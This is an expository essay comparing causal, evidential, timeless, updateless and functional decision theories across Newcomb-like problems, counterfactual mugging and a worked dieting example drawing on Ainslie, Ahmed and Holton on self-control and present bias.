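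TDT's recommendation here depends on how the agent treats what it sees. Arbital compares the problem to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a traveler is dying in the desert. A selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies will take the traveler to town only if the traveler is going to pay $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, the traveler has nothing further to gain by paying, but according to Arbital, TDT still recommends paying. The traveler sets the node for "what I do if I find myself in town", leaves earlier causes alone, and reruns everything downstream, including the driver's decision. In the rerun where the traveler refuses to pay, the driver leaves the traveler in the desert. According to Arbital, the two problems have the same structure, so the same procedure leads to one-boxing when the agent sees a full box.

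MacDermott and colleagues consider a theory they call updateful FDT, which uses the same kind of graph as TDT but conditions on what the agent has seen. It recommends taking both boxes. They don't identify it with TDT, but TDT would recommend the same if the agent treated the full box as a settled fact. So a timeless agent takes one box if its graph lets the visible contents change with the output of its computation, and both boxes if it holds them fixed.

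The comparison with the hitchhiker also suggests that judgments about such cases are not very reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the two problems as exactly equivalent, with the ride corresponding to the million, yet many people think the traveler should pay and the agent should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people judge the cases differently because the money and the desert are so vivid, or because refusing to pay betrays someone who saved your life. If gratitude is the reason, people may be responding to a real moral difference that the payoffs leave out.

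### Counterfactual mugging

In transparent Newcomb, an agent with the best policy usually ends up with the million. Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging (2009) is a harder test of UDT, because the agent is asked to pay for a benefit it already knows it won't get. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns these rules and that the coin has landed tails, and must then decide whether to hand over the $100.

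Before the toss, with a perfect predictor, the two policies are worth:

Paying on tails: 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

Refusing on tails: 0

UDT therefore recommends paying, and the predictor need not be perfect. If she is right with probability p whichever policy the agent has, paying has an expected value of 5,000p − 50 and refusing has an expected value of 5,000(1 − p), so paying is better when p exceeds 0.505.

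After the toss, a causal agent refuses to pay because it would lose $100 and get nothing in return. An evidential agent also refuses, because it already knows the coin landed tails and paying isn't evidence of any benefit. Before the toss, both would have chosen to commit to paying. FDT and UDT both recommend paying because the agent does not condition on tails, so its calculation still includes the heads case.

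TDT and UDT give different recommendations here. In the hitchhiker's case, the ride to town depended on the traveler's computation, so rerunning the graph could undo it. The coin toss does not depend on the agent's computation, so a timeless agent that leaves earlier causes unchanged keeps the coin at tails. Paying then loses $100 in every scenario it considers, and it refuses. An agent that conditions on everything it has seen reaches the same answer more directly. A decision theory can recommend paying only if it has the agent give weight to heads, even though the agent knows the coin landed tails.

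*Embedded Agency* (2019) presents an equivalent problem as a card game. Alice draws a high or low card, which she may reveal, and she does best if the other player thinks it is low. If she would always show a low card, the other player can infer that a hidden card is high. An updateless Alice can therefore keep a low card hidden to protect the secret of her high ones, even though showing it seems harmless once she has drawn it. Ordinary people see the sense in this, since answering "no comment" only when they have something to hide would soon give them away.

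The card game makes the updateless answer look less strange, but people usually keep secrets in situations that recur, so a causal agent could also keep them for the sake of its reputation. The mugging happens once, and the agent gets nothing back for paying. *Embedded Agency* points out another limitation, which is that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. An agent that had never imagined a predictor with a coin had assigned no probability to the heads case beforehand, so it has to work out what its earlier self would have thought.

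### A classification on two axes

MacDermott and colleagues separate two ways in which the theories differ. One is whether the agent updates on its observations before choosing. The other is how it works out the consequences of a choice, which can be evidential (as in EDT), causal (as in CDT) or functional (as in FDT). Combining the two differences gives six theories:

| Theory | How the agent evaluates its options | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Dilemma against a twin |
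|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act and what it has seen | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets the act in a physical graph, given what it has seen | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Sets the act in a graph of computations, given what it has seen | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the policy | One box | One box | Cooperate |
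| Updateless CDT | Sets the policy in a physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Sets the policy in a graph of computations | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the transparent problem, the recommendations in the table depend only on whether a theory updates. Every updateless theory recommends taking one box, and every updating theory recommends taking both. An agent that compares policies but first conditions on seeing the million will still prefer one that takes both boxes. To act as it would have committed to act, it must choose a policy without first conditioning on its observations.

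Updateless CDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem but defecting against a twin. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy is a physical cause of the forecast, because the predictor studied how the agent decides. Intervening on the policy would therefore change the forecast. In the twin's case, the two players have the same source code, and a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) has produced a separate policy for each, so the code is a common cause of both policies. Intervening on one player's policy cuts its link to the code and leaves the twin's policy unchanged, so defecting is better whatever the twin does.

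Functional decision theory treats the same intervention as a change in how the code compiles everywhere, which changes the twin's policy too. Updatelessness cannot produce this effect, because the players in the twin's dilemma observe nothing before they move.

Whether updateless CDT recommends one-boxing depends on how the predictor gets her information. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a case they call retro blackmail. A researcher has a copy of an AI agent's original source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only when confident that the agent will pay. An agent following updateless CDT pays, because the researcher bases the forecast on the original code, and the agent's current policy has no causal effect on that forecast. By the same reasoning, if Newcomb's predictor had read only the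 source code, and not the policy compiled from it, updateless CDT would recommend two-boxing.

Some philosophers may still prefer physical causation to a graph of computations. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* defends policy-based CDT, which is meant to account for predictors and simulations while keeping CDT's notion of dependence. Barnett accepts that an agent using policy-based CDT will sometimes refuse to condition on what it has observed, and argues that this is a virtue when the agent needs to give others reliable assurances.

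EDT and updateful FDT recommend the same choices in the table, but MacDermott and colleagues expect them to disagree in XOR blackmail. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a homeowner has heard a rumor of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000. She sends it only if either there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner won't pay. Given the letter, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so a homeowner who follows EDT pays. But whether there are termites doesn't depend on anyone's computation, so one who follows FDT doesn't pay.

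The classification simplifies some of the theories. MacDermott and colleagues note that Dai intended UDT to be evidential, but they prefer to group it with FDT because the two seem to agree when a hidden cause produces the correlation. They admit the comparison is hard because neither theory has a complete formal definition.

### What if a computation had a different output?

The most serious problem for TDT, UDT and FDT is that they don't fully formalize how an agent should compare its options. What a program outputs on a given input is a mathematical fact. If an agent's program outputs "one box", then "this program outputs both boxes" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 7337". To compare its options, the agent must work out what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true.

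MacDermott and colleagues describe how an agent could learn what it needs to apply EDT, CDT and updateless CDT, but they know of no equivalent method for FDT, even in principle. For EDT, the agent could watch similar agents and record how they fared. For CDT, it could run an experiment that assigned acts at random, in a way the predictor could not foresee. For updateless CDT, the experiment would assign policies instead of acts. FDT requires knowing what would follow if the same program had a different output everywhere. Changing the program in one machine does not show this, because it only tests a different program.

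Yudkowsky and Soares deal with this by giving the agent a finished graph that already shows what depends on the agent's computation. They call working out such graphs from evidence perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They also consider having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function. Supposing this involves no contradiction, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts the output of the function the agent really uses. The agent must therefore imagine the predictor forecasting as if that function behaved differently, which brings back the original difficulty.

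They think the problem is technical rather than philosophical, because people already reason about such counterfactuals. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although it may be necessarily true. People also have some idea how others' expectations of them would change if they were inclined to act differently. The mathematical example is only partly reassuring, though, because mathematicians can discuss either possibility when they don't yet know which is true. It's much less clear what "if 7 were an even number" would mean, and an agent that can predict its own output may face the same difficulty when it considers a different output.

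One attempt to formalize UDT has trouble here. Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that needs no graph. It takes the agent's program and a program describing the environment. Starting with the best outcome, it looks for a policy and a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that if the agent's program outputs that policy, the environment will produce that outcome. It returns the first policy for which it finds a proof. In retro blackmail, the best outcome is losing nothing. There is no proof that paying leads to this outcome, because a researcher who reads that the agent would pay will blackmail it. There is a proof that refusing does, so the algorithm returns "refuse". The proof identifies every copy of the agent's program in the environment, so nobody has to mark them in advance.

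The trouble arises because logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. Suppose a program can choose High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but its code simply says "always choose Low". One can then prove in arithmetic that it does not choose Medium, and therefore that "if it chooses Medium, the outcome is 3". The algorithm may conclude that Medium is the best policy.

Soares and Fallenstein explain that this doesn't happen when the algorithm evaluates itself. If it could prove that it would not choose some policy, it would choose that policy, which would contradict the proof. As long as arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists. But this argument depends on the program being unable to prove what it will do, so it doesn't explain what "if it chose Medium" should mean for a simpler program. The algorithm also requires certainty about outcomes, and no real computer could run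 it, since it has to determine whether a proof exists.

A bargaining game from Slepnev shows another weakness of UDT. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. A human who knows that the other player is an excellent predictor following UDT writes 9. The predictor foresees this and writes 1, so it gets $1 while the human, who is the weaker reasoner, gets $9.

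Defenders of these theories argue that CDT has its own problem. When a causal agent imagines defecting while its exact copy cooperates, it is, on this view, imagining the same computation with two different outputs. Arbital compares this to imagining that 91 is prime on some occasions and composite on others. Anyone who imagines that 91 is prime should at least imagine it to be prime everywhere. Arbital allows that a causal theorist can answer that the agent is imagining only a physical change and not thinking about algorithms at all. This answer seems fair, since a stray signal could make one machine press the wrong button. The causal agent's scenario is then very unlikely, but not contradictory. The comparison still shows that a causal agent bases its choice on scenarios it hardly expects to occur.

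### How alike two reasoners must be

Even if an agent had a good account of what would follow from a different output, it would still need to know where else its computation runs. Exact copies with the same input are easy to identify. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether an agent would still recognize its own algorithm if someone had rewritten it in another programming language or deliberately disguised it. They also ask about algorithms that never refer to the agent's algorithm but tend to agree with it, and about people who predict the agent from a rough idea of its character. According to Arbital, it is doubtful that TDT's graphs can represent anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places.

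Yudkowsky and Soares use a looser standard. In their example, two calculators may differ in design as long as both compute the same sum. Similarly, the predictor in Newcomb's problem need not run the agent's decision function if she has an accurate model of it. An imperfect model weakens the dependence between her prediction and that function but doesn't remove it. The looser standard makes FDT more widely applicable, but it also requires more judgment. If two people both reason "defecting pays better, so I'll defect" but differ in almost everything else about how they think, whether they are computing the same function depends on how much of their thinking one includes in it.

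The answer can decide what the agent should do. Suppose there is a probability s that the other player in the prisoner's dilemma is running the agent's computation. Otherwise, the other player decides independently and cooperates with probability c. If the agent sets its output to "cooperate", the other player cooperates with probability s + (1 − s)c. If it sets its output to "defect", that probability is (1 − s)c. With the payoffs used here, TDT gives:

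Cooperating: 2[s + (1 − s)c] − 1

Defecting: 2(1 − s)c

Cooperating is better by 2s − 1, so the agent cooperates if s is greater than one half, whatever c is. To determine s, the agent has to know why the two players' choices match, and not only how often. The two strangers in the previous section match in 82 percent of games, although s is zero. Two players who share a computation half the time, and otherwise choose independently and at random, match in only 75 percent of games, although s is one half.

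## The dieting case under all four theories

Before Zvi Mowshowitz gave up his garlic knots, he had repeatedly tried and failed to commit himself in advance to eating less. He gave them up without needing a commitment, because he now made decisions by asking which rule would be best to follow. He extended the method to the rest of his diet, cutting three meals a day to two and giving up all snacks. He also weighed himself daily and made his rules stricter or looser depending on the result. Years later, he read about TDT and concluded that he had been using it.

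Mowshowitz is cautious about why it worked. He writes that diets like his almost never succeed, and he lists five advantages he thinks he had: unusually strong willpower in such matters, a liking for rules, full belief in what he was doing, a life that let him tolerate hunger for a while, and a habit of treating every change as permanent. He also cut out a third of his meals and watched the scale, so we can't tell from his weight loss how much the reasoning contributed. One reader of his essay suggested that picturing the benefits as already present explained the whole effect. Another had reasoned in a similar way before and still gave in to temptation.

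Other readers disagreed about what the theories recommend. One argued that one day of dieting has so little effect that a causal agent will always eat the knots, while an agent following EDT, TDT or UDT will diet. A second thought that CDT and UDT would recommend the same thing. A third pointed out that with present bias, the selves at different times are in effect different agents, since each wants to eat now and have the others abstain. That makes the case a prisoner's dilemma between selves, but only because their preferences differ. Each reader is right under certain assumptions, which a small example can show.

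### One snack in numbers

Suppose a snack gives the dieter 10 units of utility when eaten and costs 15 in health later on. The dieter's present bias halves the weight of everything that comes later. There are 100 more evenings after tonight. At the shop door, the dieter values the snacks like this:

Tonight's snack: 10 − 0.5 × 15 = +2.5

Each later snack: 0.5 × (10 − 15) = −2.5

At noon, all the snacks are in the future, so tonight's snack is also worth −2.5. The dieter's preference reverses on the way to the shop. Natalie Gold, a philosopher who discusses similar cases involving biscuits, stresses that the shift is temporary and predictable, and that the person has learned nothing new.

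The halving is a simple version of the formula that most behavioral economists use for present bias. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (2012) that the formula multiplies the value of anything not imminent by a fixed fraction, on top of a steady discount for each unit of delay. The steady discount alone would not produce the dieter's problem. If the dieter halved the 15 only because it arrives a year after each snack, every later snack would also look worth eating, and all four theories would recommend eating every evening.

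With present bias, the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. These are the totals from tonight's point of view:

| | Abstain on all later evenings | Eat on all later evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain tonight | 0 | −250 |
| Eat tonight | +2.5 | −247.5 |

Eating tonight is better by 2.5 in both columns, as two-boxing is better by $1,000. But if eating tonight makes eating on later evenings more likely, the dieter also has to count those snacks. Call the increase in the chance of eating on each later evening the rise. Then:

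Eating minus abstaining = 2.5 − 100 × 2.5 × rise = 2.5 − 250 × rise

Abstaining wins if the rise is more than 1 percentage point. Lewis's formula gives the same result. The small prize is 2.5 and the large one is 250, so the accuracy threshold is 0.505, which corresponds to a rise of 1 point.

EDT and CDT use different values for the rise. Suppose that a snack tonight goes with a 5-point higher chance of a snack on each later evening, but only 0.5 points of this is an effect of eating tonight, through habit. The other 4.5 points are there because tonight's choice shows what the dieter is like. The two theories then give:

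EDT: 2.5 − 250 × 0.05 = −10, so abstain

CDT: 2.5 − 250 × 0.005 = +1.25, so eat

Arif Ahmed's *Self-Control and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2018) bases an argument about self-control on this contrast. According to Richard Pettigrew's review of *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, which includes the chapter, Ahmed thinks that resisting temptation now is unlikely to cause enough resistance later to be worthwhile, but is likely to be evidence of it. CDT would then recommend giving in, while EDT might well recommend resisting.

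### When a causal dieter abstains too

CDT and UDT agree when the dieter has no present bias. Tonight's snack is then worth 10 − 15 = −5, so a causal dieter abstains even if tonight's choice has no bearing on any other evening. One snack has only a small effect, but that is no reason to eat it, because the pleasure is small too.

A threshold effect can change this. Suppose there is no present bias, but health suffers only if the dieter eats on more than 50 of the 101 evenings. The total damage is then 1,515, or 15 per snack if the dieter eats every evening. Tonight's snack makes a difference only if the dieter will eat on exactly 50 of the later evenings. If every number of later snacks from 0 to 100 is equally likely, this has a probability of 1/101, and the expected damage from tonight's snack is 15, as before. But if the dieter is sure to eat on at least 80 later evenings, or on no more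 than 20, tonight's snack adds no damage. CDT recommends the snack in both cases, although a dieter who eats on at least 80 later evenings will suffer the full damage.

A causal dieter with present bias can still act at noon to prevent tonight's snack. Bermúdez, in his introduction to *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, describes the "sophisticated" chooser, who foresees giving in and accepts some loss to remove the option. At noon, tonight's snack is worth −2.5, so a dieter who expects to eat it would accept up to 2.5 units of inconvenience to avoid it by walking home along another street. Mowshowitz's failed attempts at commitment were of this general kind. Such attempts work only if the dieter thinks of the problem in time and finds a commitment that holds.

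The numbers also depend on what utility measures. Pettigrew describes a proposal by Johanna Thoma and Alfred Mele to distinguish the preferences that move people to act from their considered judgments about what is best. The craving changes what moves the dieter, but the dieter may think all along that the snack is a bad idea. If utility follows considered judgment, the halving disappears and CDT recommends abstaining. None of the four theories determines which of the two utility should measure, because each takes the agent's utilities as given.

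This makes it hard to credit Mowshowitz's success to TDT in particular. When he asks about enjoying, today, the effect of never having eaten the knots, he judges a whole series of choices together, as TDT might. But he also treats the benefits of abstaining as immediate, so his present bias doesn't discount them. In the example, that second change is enough to make a causal dieter abstain.

### The same evenings under TDT and UDT

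Under TDT, what matters besides habit is whether later evenings run the same computation as tonight's. Let s be the probability that a given later evening does. Setting tonight's output to "eat" rather than "abstain" then raises the chance of a snack on that evening by s, plus roughly the 0.5 points that come from habit:

Eating minus abstaining = 2.5 − 250 × (s + 0.005)

If every later evening runs the same computation, the rise is a full 100 points and eating is worth −247.5. If the shared computation accounts for all 4.5 points not due to habit, eating is worth −10 under TDT, as it is under EDT. But those 4.5 points may come mostly from a lasting fondness for garlic, which would make later snacks likely regardless of how tonight's reasoning ended. If only 0.3 of them come from the shared computation, the total rise is 0.8 points and eating is worth +0.5. TDT then recommends eating, while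 EDT recommends abstaining.

Some people's evenings vary more than others'. A reader who used Mowshowitz's method to floss every night thought it suited flossing especially well because the situation hardly varies. Another reader noticed that people sometimes turn down junk food because they have been eating it all week. For such people, a snack tonight could make a snack tomorrow less likely, in which case EDT would favor eating even more strongly.

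UDT's recommendation depends on which of the dieter's preferences it uses. The definition of UDT specifies that the agent uses its earlier probabilities, but it doesn't specify what to do if the agent's utilities have changed since. The choice matters here:

| Policy | Value at noon today | Value at the shop door tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain every evening | 0 | 0 |
| Eat tonight only | −2.5 | +2.5 |
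| Eat every evening | −252.5 | −247.5 |

The best policy is to abstain every evening according to the dieter's preferences at noon, but to eat tonight and start abstaining tomorrow according to the preferences at the door. Tomorrow evening, the same procedure will again favor eating that night and abstaining from the next day on, so the dieter eats every evening.

Thoma raises a similar objection to theories in which people choose plans rather than acts. As Bermúdez reports, the shifted preferences reappear when people compare plans, because a plan that allows an exception for tonight's temptation usually looks better than one that doesn't. A dieter can block the exception by comparing only rules that treat all evenings alike. At the door, "always eat" is worth −247.5 and "always abstain" is worth 0. TDT imposes this restriction if the evenings really share one computation, because the dieter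 then cannot set tonight's output without setting the others. UDT imposes it only if the policies cannot mention the date.

Using the noon preferences avoids the difficulty, but needs a defense. In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso distinguish two standards for deciding which preferences are rational. One is consistency, meaning that preferences don't change temporarily as a reward gets close. The other is getting the goods the person would choose from the greatest distance. Both standards favor the noon self here. But a dieter at the door who rejects them has no reason to defer to the noon self, and UDT's rule about probabilities doesn't supply one.

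Thoma raises a related puzzle for anyone who treats the selves as players in a prisoner's dilemma. It isn't clear why rationality should require tonight's self to consider the others' preferences if the selves are separate enough to be players, or why the newest preferences don't replace the old ones if the selves are one person. TDT partly avoids the puzzle, since the dieter abstains to satisfy tonight's preferences about later evenings and need not care what the later selves want.

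### The last evening and the evenings already past

On the last evening, there are no later snacks to consider. A dieter following CDT or EDT values the snack at +2.5 and eats it. If the rise is 5 points, EDT recommends abstaining only while more than 20 evenings remain, because each remaining evening adds 0.125 to the case for abstaining.

A known end date creates a further problem for an evidential dieter who is sure to follow EDT to the end. This dieter foresees eating on each of the last 20 evenings whatever happens before then, so earlier choices are not evidence about those evenings. On the evening just before them, the choice is therefore not evidence about any later evening, and the dieter eats then too. The same reasoning applies to the evening before that, and so on back to tonight. Uncertainty about either the end date or one's own future reasoning blocks this argument, and most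 dieters are quite uncertain about both.

Evenings that the dieter remembers make no difference under CDT or EDT. Tonight's choice can't affect them, and it isn't evidence about them because the dieter already knows what happened. But Mowshowitz asked himself about never having had the knots, including the ones he remembered eating.

Under TDT, the answer depends on how the agent treats its memories, as it did with transparent boxes. Suppose it is the last of 101 evenings, the dieter has snacked on the previous 100, and the health costs of those snacks are still to come. Each past snack is now worth −7.5, because the pleasure is over and the halved cost remains. If the dieter lets the remembered evenings vary with the output of the computation, "eat" is worth 2.5 − 750 = −747.5 and "abstain" is worth 0. If the dieter holds them fixed, eating is worth +2.5. Under the first calculation, the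 dieter abstains tonight to avoid the costs of snacks already eaten, which is hard to accept for someone who clearly remembers eating them.

UDT recommends abstaining on the last evening if it uses the preferences from before the series began, when every snack was worth −2.5. This reason for abstaining does not depend on any correlation between evenings.

### Willpower as self-prediction

Ainslie's theory of willpower also treats tonight's choice as a sign of later choices, but for him the sign has effects. He rejects the flat cut for everything later, and argues that people discount by a hyperbolic curve:

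Value now = value if immediate ÷ (1 + k × delay)

The constant k measures impatience. Ainslie (2007), in *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, reports that hundreds of people have told him they would prefer $100 now to $200 in three years, but $200 in nine years to $100 in six. A k of 0.5 per year produces this pattern. The $200 in three years is worth $80 now, which is less than the immediate $100. But $200 in nine years is worth about $36 now, which is more than the $25 that $100 in six years is worth.

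A person who discounts like this has a series of selves whose interests partly conflict. Every self wants a healthy old age, but each also wants to be the one who makes an exception. Ainslie compares them to countries at war that still share an interest in avoiding nuclear weapons. The selves can reach a truce if each treats its own choice as a test case for later choices. Giving in then does more harm than the snack alone would, because it reduces the person's confidence that they will resist next time, and with it the reward they can expect from resisting.

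He illustrates this with a game in which members of a lecture audience take turns saying "cooperate" or "defect". Anyone who cooperates earns a dime for everyone in the room, including themselves, and anyone who defects earns a dollar for themselves. The game ends at an unpredictable point after at least 20 people have played. Cooperating costs a player 90 cents, so it pays only if it leads more than nine later players to cooperate who would otherwise have defected. That can happen because later players use the pattern so far to guess what others will do, so a single defection may end a run of cooperation, although one cooperator can't reverse a run of defections.

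Each choice in this game is evidence about later choices, but it also influences them, because the later players see it. A causal agent could cooperate because of that influence. If the dieter's evenings work the same way, tomorrow's self will remember tonight's snack, expect to abstain less often in the future, and have less to gain by abstaining.

Experiments on bundled choices support the theory's account of choosing for a whole series at once, but self-prediction is harder to observe. Ainslie asked people trying to break a bad habit whether a lapse today would make it harder to resist tomorrow, and they were almost as likely to answer no as yes. He takes this as a sign that people know little about how their own willpower works. It could also mean that the effect is small for many people.

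Ainslie applies this theory to Newcomb's problem. He suggests that people feel drawn to taking only the opaque box because they recognize a familiar situation in which they are their own predictor. The opaque box corresponds to everything a person expects to gain over time by resisting their greatest temptation, and the clear box to the pleasure of giving in just this once. The opaque box is full for people who usually resist, but empty for those who know from experience that they usually give in, because they expect little from resisting. Ainslie calls this "diagnostic thinking that is also causal", because what people learn about themselves from one choice changes their motives for the next.

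Ainslie's theory may even give a causal dieter a reason to abstain on the last evening. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, someone offers you a large sum for sincerely intending to drink a disgusting but harmless toxin. You collect the money before the time comes to drink, and are then free not to. But if you expect to back out, it is hard to see how you can intend to drink. Ainslie's solution is that you stake the credibility of your later intentions on drinking the toxin. Similarly, a dieter with no more garlic knots ahead may still have cigarettes to give up or deadlines to meet, and breaking one resolution could weaken the others.

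### Monterosso's problem

To support the claim that people abstain because of the precedent, Ainslie uses a thought experiment from his collaborator John Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that whatever she does now, she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, so refusing this cigarette seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that whatever she does now, she will never smoke again after today, one last cigarette seems harmless. Ainslie asked lecture audiences whether she had any incentive to refuse in either case, and they answered with "resounding 'noes'".

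From this, Monterosso and Ainslie conclude that today's cigarette matters as a precedent, since its importance can't come from physical effects on future choices. The judgment about the smoker seems right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because the angel's news removes every connection between this cigarette and later ones, including any physical effect on her craving. In the snack example, the same kind of news sets the rise to zero under each theory, so eating tonight is worth +2.5 under CDT, EDT and TDT, and under UDT if it uses tonight's preferences.

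For a better test, suppose a different angel promises to erase every trace of tonight's cigarette from the smoker's body and memory by morning, but says nothing about what she will choose later. She can no longer set herself a precedent, because tomorrow she won't know what she did. Her choice may still be evidence of the kind of smoker she is. If she follows causal decision theory she would smoke, and if she follows evidential decision theory she might not. Anyone who thinks she still has a reason to refuse is responding to something other than the effects Ainslie describes.

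### Is the evidence also a cause?

The opaque box in Ainslie's version differs from Newcomb's because it contains expectations about the person's own later conduct, which tonight's choice can still change. His reading may explain why people are drawn to one-boxing, but it does not show that one-boxing is right when the money is already in place. Horacio Arló-Costa's *Models of preference reversals and personal rules* (2005) examines whether Ainslie's theory can solve Newcomb's problem and compares it with other theories of choice, which seem at least as able to accommodate preference reversals. If they are, the reversals don't favor Ainslie's account of the will over its rivals.

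CDT's recommendation to the dieter depends on how large the causal part of the rise is. In the example, it is 0.5 points, all from habit. If remembering tonight's snack would weaken the dieter's resolve enough to add another 0.6 points, the causal rise would be 1.1 points, eating would be worth 2.5 − 2.75 = −0.25, and CDT would recommend abstaining. Ainslie's theory makes an effect of this size plausible, while Ahmed assumes that the effect is usually too small to change CDT's recommendation. They disagree about human psychology, and the size of the effect may vary from person to person.

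In his lecture notes on *Strength of Will*, Richard Holton (2009) states the beliefs that are supposed to have this effect as two conditionals: if I hold out now, I will hold out in the future, and if I don't hold out now, I won't. He asks whether they are accurate. A dieter who has held out many times and relapsed each time has good reason to doubt the first, and one who has recovered from several lapses has good reason to doubt the second. If the conditionals are false and only the dieter's belief in them produces the restraint, the method depends on a mistake.

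They might also be true because the dieter believes them. Holton compares this with self-signaling, in which people do something because of what it would show about them. In one experiment, people kept their hands in cold water longer if they had heard that this indicated a strong heart. Endurance motivated in this way no longer reflects the state of the heart. Holton suggests that resisting temptation may be different, because there is no hidden condition for the behavior to reveal. Someone who refrains from smoking in order to believe they can refrain is still refraining.

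Ainslie makes a similar point about Calvinists who did good works to have a sign that God had saved them. If the ability to do good for any reason is a sign of being saved, then good works done for the sake of that sign still count as one. A dieter's restraint tonight, though, proves only that the dieter can abstain tonight. It is evidence about tomorrow only if the dieter's wish to be someone who abstains will still be strong enough then.

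Michael Bratman, a philosopher who studies planning and intention, takes seriously J. J. C. Smart's warning that the advantages of a general habit of sticking to plans do not directly show what to do on one occasion, once a person has reopened the question. The warning also applies to Mowshowitz's reasoning. "Always abstain" may be the best rule, but a dieter at the door can ask why that is a reason to abstain now. Ainslie can answer that breaking the rule now makes it harder to keep later. An evidential dieter can answer that breaking it now is evidence of breaking it later. If breaking the rule now has little effect on later choices and is only weak evidence about them, a dieter following CDT or EDT has no answer.

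Bratman's account does not need a link between evenings. He holds that people should not form an intention that they believe they should abandon when the time comes. On this principle, a dieter at noon can't rationally intend to abstain if it will be rational to eat at the door. Holton explains that Bratman allows the intention by adding a "no regret" condition. It can be rational to stick to a resolution if the person would later be glad to have kept it and would regret having broken it. The dieter meets this condition because only the snack's harm remains once the pleasure is over. The condition covers the last evening as easily as any other, which neither EDT nor an appeal to a causal effect on later snacks can do.

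Holton doubts that anticipated regret explains every case where persistence is rational. He imagines Yuri, who loves two women and vows lifelong commitment to whichever he is with. Yuri should settle on one of them, but he may be so contented by nature that he would not regret either choice.

### What the dieter already knows

EDT recommends abstaining only if tonight's choice gives the dieter new evidence about the outcome. Eells argues that knowing one's own beliefs and desires can screen off a correlation, which is somewhat plausible here because the dieter can feel the craving before deciding. Suppose 4.1 of the 4.5 non-causal points arise because eating indicates a strong appetite. A dieter who already knows how strong the appetite is learns nothing more about it by eating, which leaves 0.4 points of evidence and 0.5 of habit, for a total of 0.9. Eating is then worth 2.5 − 2.25 = +0.25,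 so EDT recommends it.

A long record has the same effect. Suppose the dieter has some fixed chance of eating on any evening, and starts out thinking that every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. After n evenings with k snacks, the estimated chance of a snack on a later evening is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Eating tonight changes the estimate to (k + 2)/(n + 3), and abstaining changes it to (k + 1)/(n + 3). The difference is 1/(n + 3), whatever k is. Adding the 0.5 points from habit gives these results:

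| Evenings on record | Rise from evidence | Total rise | Eating minus abstaining under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 points | 33.8 points | −82.1 |
| 19 | 4.5 points | 5.0 points | −10.1 |
| 98 | 1.0 points | 1.5 points | −1.2 |
| 400 | 0.2 points | 0.7 points | +0.6 |

From the 198th remembered evening on, EDT recommends the snack, both to a dieter who has always abstained and to one who has always given in. Each already has so much evidence about their own behavior that one more evening adds little.

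Pettigrew points out that Ahmed's argument can run in either direction. It can start from EDT and conclude that people should resist temptation, or start from the premise that they should resist and conclude that EDT is correct. The second version requires EDT to recommend resisting whenever resisting is rational. That version is weakened because EDT recommends resisting to a beginner but not to a dieter with 400 evenings on record, even though eating every evening harms both dieters' health equally.

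A defender of EDT can reply that the calculation leaves out the dieter's reasoning. The record covers evenings when the dieter chose in the old way, so it is weaker evidence about someone who has just begun to choose differently. On the evening Mowshowitz first asked his question about the knots, his many earlier purchases were a poor guide to what he would do next. Similarly, a dieter who decides to eat tonight because 400 evenings have made the choice uninformative can use the same argument tomorrow. If accepting it tonight raises the chance of accepting it on each later evening by even half a point, the total rise is back above 1 point and EDT recommends abstaining. TDT counts this connection from the start, because a dieter who works through the same argument on a later evening is running the same computation.

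## When a hidden common cause produces the correlation

A lasting fondness for garlic would make the dieter likely to snack later, whatever they decided tonight. Critics of EDT usually rely on cases in which a common cause like this produces the whole correlation. In these cases, a hidden factor harms people and also makes them more likely to do something pleasant, but the pleasant act itself does no harm.

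| Case | Hidden cause | Act it encourages | Harm it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | A lesion or gene | Smoking | Lung cancer |
| Chewing gum | A gene | Chewing gum | Throat abscesses |
| Toxoplasmosis | A parasite | Petting cats | Illness |
| Chocolate | The first stage of a migraine | Eating chocolate | A headache |

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a taste for cigarettes and cancer, and smoking does not cause cancer. Since real cigarettes do cause cancer, many people find it hard to judge the case as described, and several authors have replaced it. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, uses toxoplasmosis, an infection with a parasite that lives mainly in cats. Infected rats are less afraid of cats, and some researchers have speculated that the parasite also attracts people to them.

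Nozick's 1969 paper, which began the philosophical debate, already included cases of this kind. Gibbard and Harper later described one in which King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. Kings who do this face more revolts, but only because kings with an ignoble bearing are more likely both to do it and to provoke a revolt.

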